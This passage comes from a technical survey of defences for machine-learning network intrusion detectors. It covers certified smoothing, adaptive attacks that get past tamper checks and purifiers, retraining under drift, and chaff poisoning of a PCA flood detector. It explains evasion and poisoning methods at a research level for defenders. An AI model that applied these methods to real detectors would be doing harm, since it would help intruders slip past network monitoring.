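Smoothing guarantees that no change within distance R alters the smoothed label, but not that the label is correct. If the attacker in the linear example sends the same packets at half speed, the flow becomes (0.60, 0.60, 0.40) and the detector wrongly labels it benign. The certified radius of this wrong label is 0.374, more than three times that of the original attack.

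Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test flows that get the correct label and have a certified radius of at least a given size. Calculating it requires true labels, which an operator doesn't have for live traffic.

A feasible change can also exceed the certified radius. Sending the original attack's packets 15% more slowly moves the flow by 0.114, just outside the radius of 0.107, and evades the detector. The certificate is still correct because it covers only changes within the radius.

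Raj and colleagues list the CLEVER score among their certified metrics, but it is only meant to estimate the smallest change that causes an error. It does not guarantee that smaller changes will cause no error.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to find the most common label. They then classify 100,000 new copies, count how many get that label, and calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They use one minus this bound for p_B. If the lower bound is one half or less, the system abstains.

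At the same rate of agreement, fewer copies give a smaller certified radius. With σ at 0.25, the radius is about 0.32 if 90% of 100,000 copies agree. If 90% of 200 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A drops to about 0.82 and the radius to 0.23. Even if all 200 agree, the radius can't exceed 0.456.

The confidence level also matters on a busy network, because a failure rate of up to 0.1% per certificate allows as many as 1,000 wrong certificates among a million flows.

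Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a small image and 110 seconds to certify a large one. Getting a label without a radius takes much less computation because 100 copies may be enough, but the detector must still run 100 times for each flow. With so few copies, an attacker can also try to make the system abstain, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. Unless the operator treats abstentions as alerts, the attack may get through even though the true majority has not changed.

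### Shaping the noise to traffic features

Adding equal noise to every input makes sense for pixels, which all measure brightness on the same scale, but flow features measure different things. Even after scaling, noise that barely affects the byte count may obscure the packet rate. The common noise level has to be low enough for the most sensitive features, so the guarantee covers only the same small change in every feature.

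Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, give each feature its own amount of noise. (This is a different group from the one that built MANDA.) Suppose the noise in each feature of the linear detector is inversely proportional to that feature's weight, so that all three features disturb the score equally. If only one feature changes, the certified limits become 0.12 for duration, 0.23 for bytes and 0.08 for packet rate. Their average is 0.14, compared with 0.11 under equal noise. But the limit has fallen for packet rate, the feature an attacker can most easily use to lower the score.

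BARS learns the noise in two stages while the detector stays fixed:

1. It adjusts the noise in each feature until the noisy copies lie close to the decision boundary. Copies with the wrong label pull the noise inwards, and copies with the right label push it outwards. An extra term in the loss keeps the noise from becoming too small in any feature.
2. It scales all the noise up from zero until the average certified radius stops growing. With too little noise the radius is small because σ is small, and with too much the copies no longer agree.

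Each feature's limit is its noise level multiplied by Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the reported radius is the average of these limits. The linear version only rescales Gaussian noise, while the general version also changes the shape of its distribution.

Wang and colleagues certified three systems: Kitsune, the anomaly detector made of small autoencoders; CADE, which uses an autoencoder to find traffic from classes missing from its training data; and ACID, a supervised classifier. The CADE and ACID experiments used traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table shows average radii, with mislabelled flows counted as zero. The paper's main results for the general version rely on an approximation of the normal curve, and the last column shows the results without it.

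| System and traffic | Equal noise | BARS, linear | BARS, general | General, exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, Mirai recording | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Kitsune, SSDP flood recording | 0.78 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| ACID, benign | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

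The linear version beats equal noise in every row. The general version's larger radii are less trustworthy. When computed with the exact curve, its radii are smaller than those of equal noise for both Kitsune recordings and all four ACID classes, and it isn't clear why an approximation should enlarge a proven radius.

A more basic problem is that the general version's proof compares the original flow under one noise distribution with the altered flow under another, which depends on the attacker's change. A defender who doesn't know the change can't sample from the second distribution. In the linear version the two distributions are identical, so its guarantee has the usual meaning.

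Even the linear version is harder to use on live traffic than in a test. BARS learns separate noise for each class, but an operator doesn't know a new flow's class. If the operator chose the noise by the detector's label, an attacker who changed the label would also change the noise, and the proof assumes the noise stays the same.

For Kitsune, BARS certifies only packets that the detector classifies as benign. It skips every packet that Kitsune flags, on the grounds that such packets lie far from the boundary. The certificates therefore guarantee that a small change to a certified packet won't raise an alert. They don't cover evasion, in which an attacker alters malicious packets so that they pass, as Han and colleagues did with most of the attacks they altered.

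On one graphics card, with 10,000 noisy copies per packet, certifying 1,000 Kitsune packets took 14 seconds with the linear version and 20 with the general one. Certifying 10,000 benign flows for ACID took 30 to 35 seconds, so a day's traffic of a million flows would take about an hour. But Kitsune scores every packet, and one of its test recordings has 500 packets a second. Certifying packets at that rate would require seven to ten such cards.

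Exact verification methods, which analyse the network's calculations directly, took 7,400 to 14,100 seconds on the same number of Kitsune packets. Wang and colleagues ran these methods 100 times to find the largest radius, but a binary search would need about seven runs, so the comparison exaggerates BARS's speed advantage. BARS would still be much faster than exact methods using a binary search.

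Shaped noise can also be added to training data, but this gives no proof of robustness. After Wang and colleagues retrained ACID on flows with shaped noise, PGD's success rate against FTP password guessing fell from 100% to 40%, compared with 48% after retraining with equal noise. An attack based on a generative network still succeeded 85% of the time. Both attacks could change each feature by up to 0.2, more than the average certified radius for that class.

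### Certifying only what the attacker controls

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as outgoing packet counts and TCP flags. The detectors are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read each flow as text. Li tuned them on labelled flows and noisy copies of those flows. On CIC-IDS-2018 (the same dataset as CSE-CIC-IDS2018), training with the noisy copies raised LLaMA3's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 21%, which is worse than guessing among four classes, to 76%.

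With noise on all features, certified accuracy was only 4%, and the system abstained on 68% of flows instead of 8%. But that model had never trained with noise on the other features. The table shows certified accuracy, in per cent, from Li's fairer comparison for LLaMA3, in which each model trained with the kind of noise it was later tested with.

| Dataset | Noisy copies per training flow | Controllable features only | All features |
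|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 2 | 76 | 57 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 4 | 61 | 45 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 2 | 82 | 99 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 4 | 88 | 99 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 2 | 4 | 67 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 4 | 76 | 58 |

Neither method is better in every case, and the amount of noisy training can matter more than the choice of features. Li also certified the models trained with noise on all features on random sets of features, each as large as the controllable set. Certified accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 70% for the controllable features. The advantage of restricting the noise to controllable features is therefore that the guarantee concerns changes an attacker might make, not that certification is easier in general.

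A radius of 0.05 is very small. An attacker who can change each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by 0.05 can move a flow by 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. At that radius, LLaMA3's certified accuracy was 69% and Qwen3's was 55%. On HIKARI-2021, which has 25 controllable features, a per-feature budget of 0.1 would require a radius of 0.5. Li used only 200 noisy copies, so at σ = 0.25 no flow could be certified at that distance. More noise would raise the ceiling. (It's also unclear what these distances mean in packets or bytes, because the paper describes two different ways of scaling the features.)

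The gap is larger for TCP flags. A real attacker can set a flag in one action, which moves the flow by 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at this noise level. Li notes that no attacker within the certified radii can switch a flag from 0 to 1, and takes this as a sign that the guarantee is cautious, but it means the guarantee does not cover an attacker who sets a flag.

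Leaving out the features an attacker controls only indirectly is also risky. For CIC-IDS-2018, the controllable set contains no timing features, because both ends of a connection affect the gaps between packets. The proof assumes that timing features stay fixed, but an attacker can change them by waiting. The guarantee therefore does not cover slowing down, the simplest evasion in the linear example. It also does not cover many changes to the controllable features, because they would alter features that the proof assumes are fixed. For example, sending extra packets also changes the flow's overall packet rate.

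Certification would take too much computation for routine use. Certifying between 120 and 168 flows at three noise levels took one to two hours on a large graphics card, or at least seven seconds per flow at each level. At seven seconds each, a day's traffic of one million flows would take about 80 days to certify.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers' use of padding and delays, which add to existing values, from their insertion of dummy packets, which changes the packet sequence. Normal noise on packet lengths and delays never adds a packet, so it can't represent an insertion. CertTA therefore uses a smoothing method designed for both kinds of change. The published code compares this method with equal noise, BARS and a third certification method on six traffic-analysis models, including Kitsune.

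A guarantee stated in terms of padding, delays and added packets is easier to compare with a real attack than one stated as a distance between feature values. To rule out the attack by Han and colleagues, for instance, a certificate would have to cover all the decoys and delays they allowed.

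## Tests against an attacker who knows the defence

The certificates in the previous section hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the smoothing works. Most defences have no such proof. The evidence for them is that researchers attacked them and failed, which means little if the researchers didn't adapt their attacks to the defence.

Testing only against an attacker who doesn't know the defence can be misleading, as the linear detector with rounded inputs shows. Without rounding, changing each feature by 0.07 is enough to make the detector classify the original attack as benign. An attacker who doesn't know about the rounding makes only this change, which the rounding undoes, so the defence appears to prevent evasion. An attacker who knows about it can still evade the detector by increasing the change to slightly more than 0.075.

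### Putting the defence into the attacker's objective

Suppose the operator puts a transformation g in front of the detector h, and runs a tamper check c alongside it that rejects any input scoring above τ. The attacker then needs a permitted change δ for which

h(g(x + δ)) = benign and c(x + δ) ≤ τ

An adaptive test searches for a change that meets both conditions. A test that attacks h alone solves the easier problem of meeting one condition, then counts how often the resulting change also meets the other.

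Even an attack on the whole defence can fail against a detector that is not robust. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient uninformative without making the detector more robust, which is called gradient masking. In the rounded detector, a tiny change to a feature usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM would then leave the flow unchanged, and the test would show no evasions at any budget.

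Testers get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they compute the attack's direction, but they still measure success against the real defence. If the defence is random, they average the gradient over many random draws.

### Three studies of image defences

Three studies of image defences set the standard for adaptive tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector was present, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its type but not its parameters. The second attacker evaded all ten detectors, and six of them did much worse than their designers had claimed even against the first attacker, who used a stronger attack than the original tests had.

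The only remaining protection was that the attacker had to alter each image more. Five methods required no extra alteration, three required a little, and two required more only on simple data. Several of the methods resemble the tamper checks for network traffic. The table gives results on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs.

| Image detector | Similar check for traffic | Images | Caught, attacker unaware | Distance needed, attacker aware |
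|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered inputs | Detect & Reject | MNIST | 98.5% | 1.1 times |
| Network that reads activations | Pawlicki's check | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 1.3 times |
| Random neurons switched off | Part of Artifact | MNIST | 75% | 1.8 times |
| Random neurons switched off | Part of Artifact | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 5 times |

Carlini and Wagner considered the last method the only one of the ten not completely broken, although the altered photographs still looked unchanged to a person. Five times the distance might matter more in network traffic, where it could mean much longer delays or much more padding. Their first adaptive attack on this method also failed, as the method still caught 60% of the altered images. After they changed the attacker's objective, 98% got through, so one failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

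In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but seven relied on gradient masking. Some of the seven used operations such as rounding, which made gradients missing or wrong. Others had random gradients, or gradients that vanished or exploded over a long chain of calculations. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

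Two of the defeated defences closely resemble the input transformations for traffic. Guo and colleagues' strongest image transformation had kept accuracy above 60%, but the new attack reduced it to zero. Accuracy with PixelDefend, which purifies images by rebuilding them with a generative model, fell from 46% to 9%. Both defences that didn't mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. The standard version, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

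Researchers responded by testing adaptively far more often. The share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen recent defences they chose, using only known techniques. The table shows some of their results.

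| Image defence | Accuracy in earlier test | Accuracy in new test |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Hiding random pixels and rebuilding the image (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% |
| Mixing the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

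The same network had an accuracy of 43.9% with the mixing defence and 42.5% without it, so the 43.9% is misleading if reported without that baseline.

The original test overstated the diverse ensemble's robustness because the attack stopped too early. The ensemble's designers had used ten attack steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the search from new starting points and adding a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

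Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. An adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence is useful only as a first check on a new one.

### How to test each family fairly

Adversarial training is the easiest family to test, because it produces an ordinary network with usable gradients and no extra components, which the tester can attack directly. But the search may still be too weak, as it was when Nasir and colleagues used PGD steps that were even shorter, relative to the budget, than those that made the diverse ensemble look more robust than it was.

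Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the success rate.

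In the experiment by Nasir and colleagues, FGSM did more damage than PGD to both trained networks. Similarly, in the BARS experiment, after retraining with shaped noise, an attack based on a generative network succeeded about twice as often as PGD under the same limit on each feature. A PGD search that worked properly should have done at least as well, so the detector was more vulnerable than the PGD result suggests.

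Adversarial training can become less effective when combined with a defence that masks gradients. An adversarially trained version of ME-Net kept 32% accuracy in the new test, while the same kind of network kept more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst cases.

An anomaly detector or tamper check gives the attacker one more condition to satisfy. Suppose an operator runs the toy autoencoder beside the linear detector, with an error threshold of 0.11. An attacker who knows only about the linear detector sends the packets 15% more slowly, which is enough to evade it. The reconstruction error is still 0.20, so the autoencoder raises an alert. An attacker who knows about both keeps slowing down. When the flow lasts 50% longer than the original, its error is 0.10 and both detectors pass it. The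 autoencoder helps by making the attacker slow down more, but a test with only the first attacker would wrongly suggest that it stops the attack altogether.

A similar gap may affect MANDA, whose second score flags flows that change label when the system adds noise. Tramèr and colleagues examined an image detector based on a related idea, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. They found that standard attacks are detectable because the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, while PGD makes the classifier unusually confident. An attack designed to produce ordinary confidence and ordinary stability under noise reduced the detection rate to zero.

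MANDA's high detection rate on NSL-KDD was measured on Carlini-Wagner examples, which its second score should detect most easily. The attacker must also evade its first score, which is based on a flow's neighbours. But the attacker in that test had only black-box access to MANDA, so the result doesn't show how well the two scores would detect examples optimised against both.

Random and non-differentiable transformations are the hardest to test fairly. RePO+ hides random features of a flow and rebuilds them, and its closest counterpart for images is ME-Net. In ME-Net's original test, the attacker tried several starting points but didn't average over the random masks at each step. Averaging over 40 masks cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%. The attacker in the RePO+ test had a full copy of the defence, but might also have done better by averaging over many masks.

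Even with the transformation removed, attacks couldn't reduce the accuracy of ME-Net's underlying network below 10%, apparently because training on masked images had made it somewhat more robust. A failed defence may therefore still contain a useful part, which testers can find by attacking each component separately.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purifiers are random and run a long chain of steps, so computing their gradients takes a lot of memory and time. In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang and colleagues dealt with this by computing gradients one segment of the chain at a time. They also extended the attacker's objective to the intermediate stages of purification as well as the final output. Their attack beat earlier adaptive attacks on image purifiers by a large margin. The purifiers gave the most protection with a moderate number of diffusion steps.

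Later work lowered the estimates further. The 2022 paper on DiffPure, an image purifier, reported 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) cites a 2023 re-evaluation that found 51.13%, then reduces the figure to 45.83% by using exact gradients, more steps and more random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the same figure and another estimate of 46.84%. The original result was therefore much too high, although the lowest of these estimates is still nearly two-thirds of it.

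*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that the quality of an attack's gradients matters a great deal. An attack with approximate gradients left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy on 100 images. Increasing the budget eightfold had about the same effect as adding random noise, so the gradients contained no useful information. After an attack with better gradients, only nine of 64 initially correct images (14.1%) were still classified correctly, by a worst-case measure. That attack took two days on two powerful graphics cards.

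The 14.1% isn't directly comparable with ADBM's 45.83%, because results against a random defence depend on how the tester counts success. If the purifier stops an altered input nine times out of ten, a single attempt usually fails, but repeated attempts eventually succeed. For intrusion detection, the right measure depends on the attack. An intruder who needs only one connection can keep trying, while a botnet that sends thousands of flows has to evade the detector almost every time.

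Researchers haven't agreed on how to handle this randomness, and the amount of computation needed remains a problem. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new image purifier, averages over 20 random draws and uses approximate gradients where exact ones take too much computation.

The computation required is a weaker reason to skip adaptive tests when the data are network flows. The purifier that Merzouk and colleagues tested has about nine million weights and runs for 44 steps. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would need roughly five trillion arithmetic operations per flow, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second. An adaptive test on a thousand flows should therefore be practical.

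### Adaptive tests in intrusion detection

It's less clear how often researchers test intrusion-detection defences this way. Ennaji and colleagues say the field has only partly addressed adaptive attacks, and they recommend testing against them. They add that few studies of learned intrusion detectors consider adversarial attacks, partly because traffic features are constrained.

The main defence experiments described in earlier sections fit that account. The table shows which model the attacker optimised against in each one.

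| Defence | Target of the attacker's search |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Nasir and colleagues | The trained network, but with very short steps |
| Adversarial training, Dyrmishi and colleagues | The trained network |
| Activation check, Pawlicki | The classifier only |
| MANDA | The classifier, with black-box access to the check |
| Detect & Reject | A substitute network |
| RePO+ | A full copy of the defence, with different random masks |
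| Diffusion purification, Merzouk and colleagues | The classifier only |

Only three of the seven studies gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The botnet detectors hardened by Dyrmishi and colleagues and the packet version of RePO+ resisted the attacks well, but the networks trained by Nasir and colleagues still misclassified most altered flows.

These results don't show the near-total failure that was common in the image studies, but each of the three tests had gaps that may have made the defence look stronger than it was. The other four defences haven't been put through the kind of test that their image counterparts failed.

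A test can also be adaptive but unrealistic if it lets the attacker set any feature to any value. A good test of a network intrusion detector gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and allows only changes that a real attacker could make.

### Attackers who don't know the model

Outsiders rarely have the knowledge these tests assume, a central point in the dispute over whether evasion is practical. But partial knowledge can be almost as useful. Carlini and Wagner's third attacker trained a copy of the extra-class detector on a separate half of the data. Adversarial examples made against the copy evaded the real detector 98% of the time and were only 4% further from the originals than examples made when neither model had the defence.

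Debicha and colleagues also gave their attacker half of the training data when they tested Detect & Reject. But the attacker's substitute was an ordinary network without the extra "adversarial" class. The test doesn't cover an attacker who guesses that the defence is in place and trains a substitute with that class.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine image defences against attackers who couldn't see the trained parameters. In the adaptive version, the attacker sent training images to the defence, recorded its labels and trained a substitute model on the labelled images. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues also point out that a defence can pass a white-box test by masking gradients and then fail a black-box test, so testers need both.

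A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because transfer often fails even without a defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The adversarially trained ensemble that stopped most transfer attacks on intrusion detectors may be robust, or the substitute models may have become less like the target.

Repeated queries let an attacker adapt to a defence without knowing what it is. NetMasquerade's only feedback was whether its probes got through, which depends on every transformation and check in the path. Such an attack still requires that the system block traffic automatically and that nobody notice the probes. Randomness may help more here than in a white-box test, since Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that even a little noise can disrupt query attacks.

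Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method. Query access is too generous an assumption for a detector that only alerts an analyst. For such a detector, a transfer attack with a well-chosen substitute model better reflects the everyday risk. A white-box test shows how much protection would remain if the design leaked or the attacker bought a copy of the product.

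### A checklist for a credible test

Most of these points come from the image studies, with additions for network traffic:

1. State what the attacker knows, what they can change and whether they get feedback.
2. Attack the complete defence, including every transformation, tamper check and vote. Report attacks that ignore the defence separately.
3. Keep searching until more steps stop helping. Use several starting points and at least one attack that doesn't need a gradient.
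4. In feature space, raise the budget until every attack succeeds. If some never do, fix the attack before crediting the defence.
5. For a random defence, average over its random draws and say how many attempts the attacker gets.
6. Report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and count rejected benign flows as false alarms.
7. Compare the result with an undefended detector and an adversarially trained one under the same attack.
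8. Repeat the strongest attacks with real packets, and check that they still do their damage.
9. Publish the code and the trained model so that other researchers can try to break the defence.

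## Keeping a defence current as traffic and attacks change

A test measures how well a defence handles the traffic and attacks that exist at the time. Afterwards, users install new software, intruders adopt new tools and researchers publish new ways to evade detectors. Change over time in what normal or malicious traffic looks like is called concept drift. An operator can retrain the detector at fixed intervals, or only when a monitoring program detects that the traffic has changed.

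### Three kinds of change

Drift in normal traffic mainly causes false alarms. In the CICIDS2017 experiment with time-ordered data, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to as much as 1.6% within five days. On the network with a million flows a day, that would mean 6,000 more false alerts daily. A new kind of intrusion mainly causes misses, at least in a supervised detector. A new evasion method also causes misses, but among attacks the detector used to catch.

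Operators notice false alarms quickly because analysts complain about them. Missed attacks raise no alert, so a defence can stop working against evasion while the analyst's screen looks normal.

The table shows what the operator has to redo in each case.

| Defence | Normal traffic drifts | New intrusion | New evasion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Retrain on recent benign flows and freshly altered attacks | Label examples, alter them and retrain | Generate examples with the new method and retrain |
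| Anomaly detector | Refit the model and reset its threshold | Nothing, if the intrusion looks unusual | Refitting rarely helps against imitation; look for features that are harder to imitate |
| Tamper check | Refit on recent unaltered flows | Add unaltered examples, or the check may flag them | Add altered examples if the check learns from them; otherwise retest it |
| Purification | Retrain the generative model | Add examples, or the purifier may erase the attack | Retest, and perhaps change the amount of noise |
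| Randomised smoothing | Retrain the detector, usually on noisy copies | Label examples and retrain | Nothing, for changes within the certified radius |

Some of these jobs make others necessary. Pawlicki's tamper check reads the activations of the classifier's neurons, and retraining the classifier changes what each neuron responds to, so the operator has to refit the check as well. MANDA's thresholds and the noise levels in BARS also depend on the classifier. The operator can retrain a purifier without retraining the classifier, but the classifier then receives slightly different inputs, so the operator has to measure its false-alarm rate again.

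Adversarial training usually takes the most work to update. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds to generate one realistic botnet example. At that rate, one machine would need 26 hours to generate 100,000 examples, which is too long for a daily refresh. Reusing old examples saves this time but gives uneven protection. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, adversarial training cut the average attack success rate of individual models from 0.56 to 0.25, but the benefit varied with the attack and the examples used in training.

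### Whether ordinary retraining blunts an attack

Retraining a detector changes the model, so what an attacker has learned about it may no longer apply. In their 2026 draft, elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much this helps when the retraining data contain no adversarial examples. They believed it was the first such experiment on intrusion detectors.

They divided CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by day and retrained three models on each of three days: a small neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. Each day's training data were a random sample from that day and all the earlier ones. Including earlier data guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new attacks makes a model worse at detecting old ones.

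elShehaby and Matrawy assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the first day's model and could alter features directly. They used this knowledge to attack the model on the same day, after one retraining and after two. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each model detected.

| Model | Attack | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
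| Neural network | FGSM | 100 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Neural network | PGD | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional network | FGSM | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Support vector machine | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The paper's 89.6% for FGSM after two days doesn't match its accuracy and F1 for the same test, which imply about 94%. The basic iterative method gave nearly the same results as PGD.

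One retraining removed most of the attack's effect on the neural network. But PGD based on day-old knowledge still got about 10% of malicious flows past a model that missed none without an attack, and the share rose to 14% the next day. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that a carefully computed alteration becomes comparable to random noise against a constantly changing model, but these figures don't support that strong a claim.

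The convolutional network is a weaker example of recovery than its accuracy suggests, because retraining had little evasion to undo. PGD cut its accuracy from 99.7% to 58.4%, mostly by turning altered benign flows into false alarms, but the network still caught 92% of the malicious ones. An attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to alter benign flows.

The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising. Successive training sets overlapped, so the old and new decision boundaries should have been fairly similar, and an attack that fooled the old model every time would normally still fool the new one some of the time. The dataset's creators staged different attacks on different days, so the training data may have changed more abruptly than it would on a working network. The experiment also doesn't show whether the new data caused the recovery, because it didn't include a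 model retrained on the old data from a new random start.

The dataset supplied the correct labels for every retraining, which is a bigger obstacle to using this result. On a live network, an attack that evades the detector is logged as benign traffic. If the operator retrains on the detector's labels, the next model learns to classify such flows as benign.

Retraining also does little against an attacker who makes a larger change than necessary. In the linear example, one step of adversarial training raised the slowdown needed for evasion from 15% to about 40%, but an attacker who sends the packets at half speed gets past both the original and the retrained model. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes such as random padding, which don't depend on the model's gradients.

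An update can even introduce a new vulnerability. Angioni and colleagues studied negative flips, in which the new model misclassifies an altered input that the old model classified correctly.

### Continuous adversarial training

Adversarial training needs altered examples, and real attackers supply some for free. elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, propose collecting them from live inputs:

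1. Train a neural network in the usual way and put it into service.
2. Run a separate tamper check on the inputs the network has already classified. The check reads the output of the network's last layers, where a small alteration often has a large effect.
3. Attach the correct class to each input that the check flags, and repeat examples of the rarer class until the two classes are equally common.
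4. Update the network on this batch without returning to the full training set.
5. Repeat at the next training session.

The update in step 4 risks catastrophic forgetting. ACAT's main remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss. In its standard form, this is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new batch, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's predictions on old data depend on that weight. Changing an unimportant weight therefore adds little to the penalty, while changing an important one adds a lot. Fine-tuning, the alternative, has no penalty and relies on someone adjusting the training settings by hand at each session.

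The published test used a spam filter. An attacker can swap words in spam for synonyms without breaking the message. The filter was 98.07% accurate on ordinary emails from the Enron collection. elShehaby and colleagues used a standard attack to produce 505 altered emails that evaded the filter. On a test set of altered and unaltered emails, the filter was 69.70% accurate.

After three training sessions, EWC had raised accuracy to 88.0% and fine-tuning to 96.36%. The paper says that the confidence intervals mostly overlap, but its standard deviations over five runs give intervals after the last session of about 86.5% to 89.5% for EWC and 94.8% to 97.9% for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was clearly better on this test. EWC better preserved accuracy on the original training emails, which stayed at about 99.6%, compared with a low of 97.81% under fine-tuning.

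Most of the improvement came in the first session, as one would expect if every session contained the same kind of alteration. One attack, made to evade the original filter, produced all the altered emails. The test therefore shows that the filter can learn from captured examples, but not that it can keep up with an attacker who changes methods after each update.

The tamper check caught all the altered emails in its test but wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones. The researchers seem to have duplicated some emails before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same email may have appeared in both. Even if the 7% is accurate, it would be a serious problem on the network with 100 attacks among a million daily flows, because the check would flag about 70,000 benign flows a day.

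That makes step 3 the hardest part. If the operator labels every flagged flow as an attack, the detector learns from 70,000 wrong labels a day. An operator who uses the detector's own labels instead adds every successful evasion to the training data as benign. The experiment took its labels from the Enron collection, but an operator would need an analyst to supply them.

ACAT classified 10,000 emails in 12.58 seconds, against 41.69 seconds for a system that checks each email for tampering before classifying it. ACAT is faster because it runs the check later, so an altered input gets through the first time and helps to stop similar ones only after the next update. This may be acceptable for spam, but it would not stop an intruder who needs to get in only once.

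The group published a version for network detectors in 2025. Matrawy (2025), in *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, describes the network results as feature-space results, so they do not show whether the method works on altered packets.

### Recent work on updating detectors

Research on updating intrusion detectors has largely developed apart from research on evasion. *Replay or Regret* (Costagliola, Ekinci and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of continual learning, which update a model on new data while trying to preserve what it has already learned. *AdaptiveOnline-IDS* (Niknami and Wu, 2026) trains a detector on a sequence of tasks and examines how much their order matters. Its listed contributions concern new attacks, forgetting and a model small enough to deploy easily, not resistance to evasion.

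In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) set up an environment in which an attacking agent and a defending agent both improve over time. This models the maintenance problem better than a fixed set of altered flows, because the attacker faces a new defence after each update.

### Poisoning the updates

A detector that learns from live traffic lets outsiders contribute to its training data. An attacker can use this to shift the baseline before the real attack begins.

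*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector of traffic floods on Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It treated the four strongest directions as normal behaviour and raised an alert when too much of the current traffic lay outside them. The study assumed that the operator retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic, minus anything the detector had flagged.

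The attacker plans to send a flood between two sites. During the week before, they add bursts of extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The bursts increase the variation on that route, so PCA starts to treat variation there as normal. When the flood comes, less of it lies outside the directions PCA treats as normal. The table shows how many floods the detector then missed.

| Poisoning | Traffic added to the affected links | Floods missed |
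|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.67% |
| One week, attacker sees only their own link | 10% on average | 28% |
| One week, attacker sees all links and future traffic | 10% on average | 38% |
| Three weeks, slow growth | 5% more each week | 50% |
| Three weeks, fast growth | 15% more each week | Over 70% |

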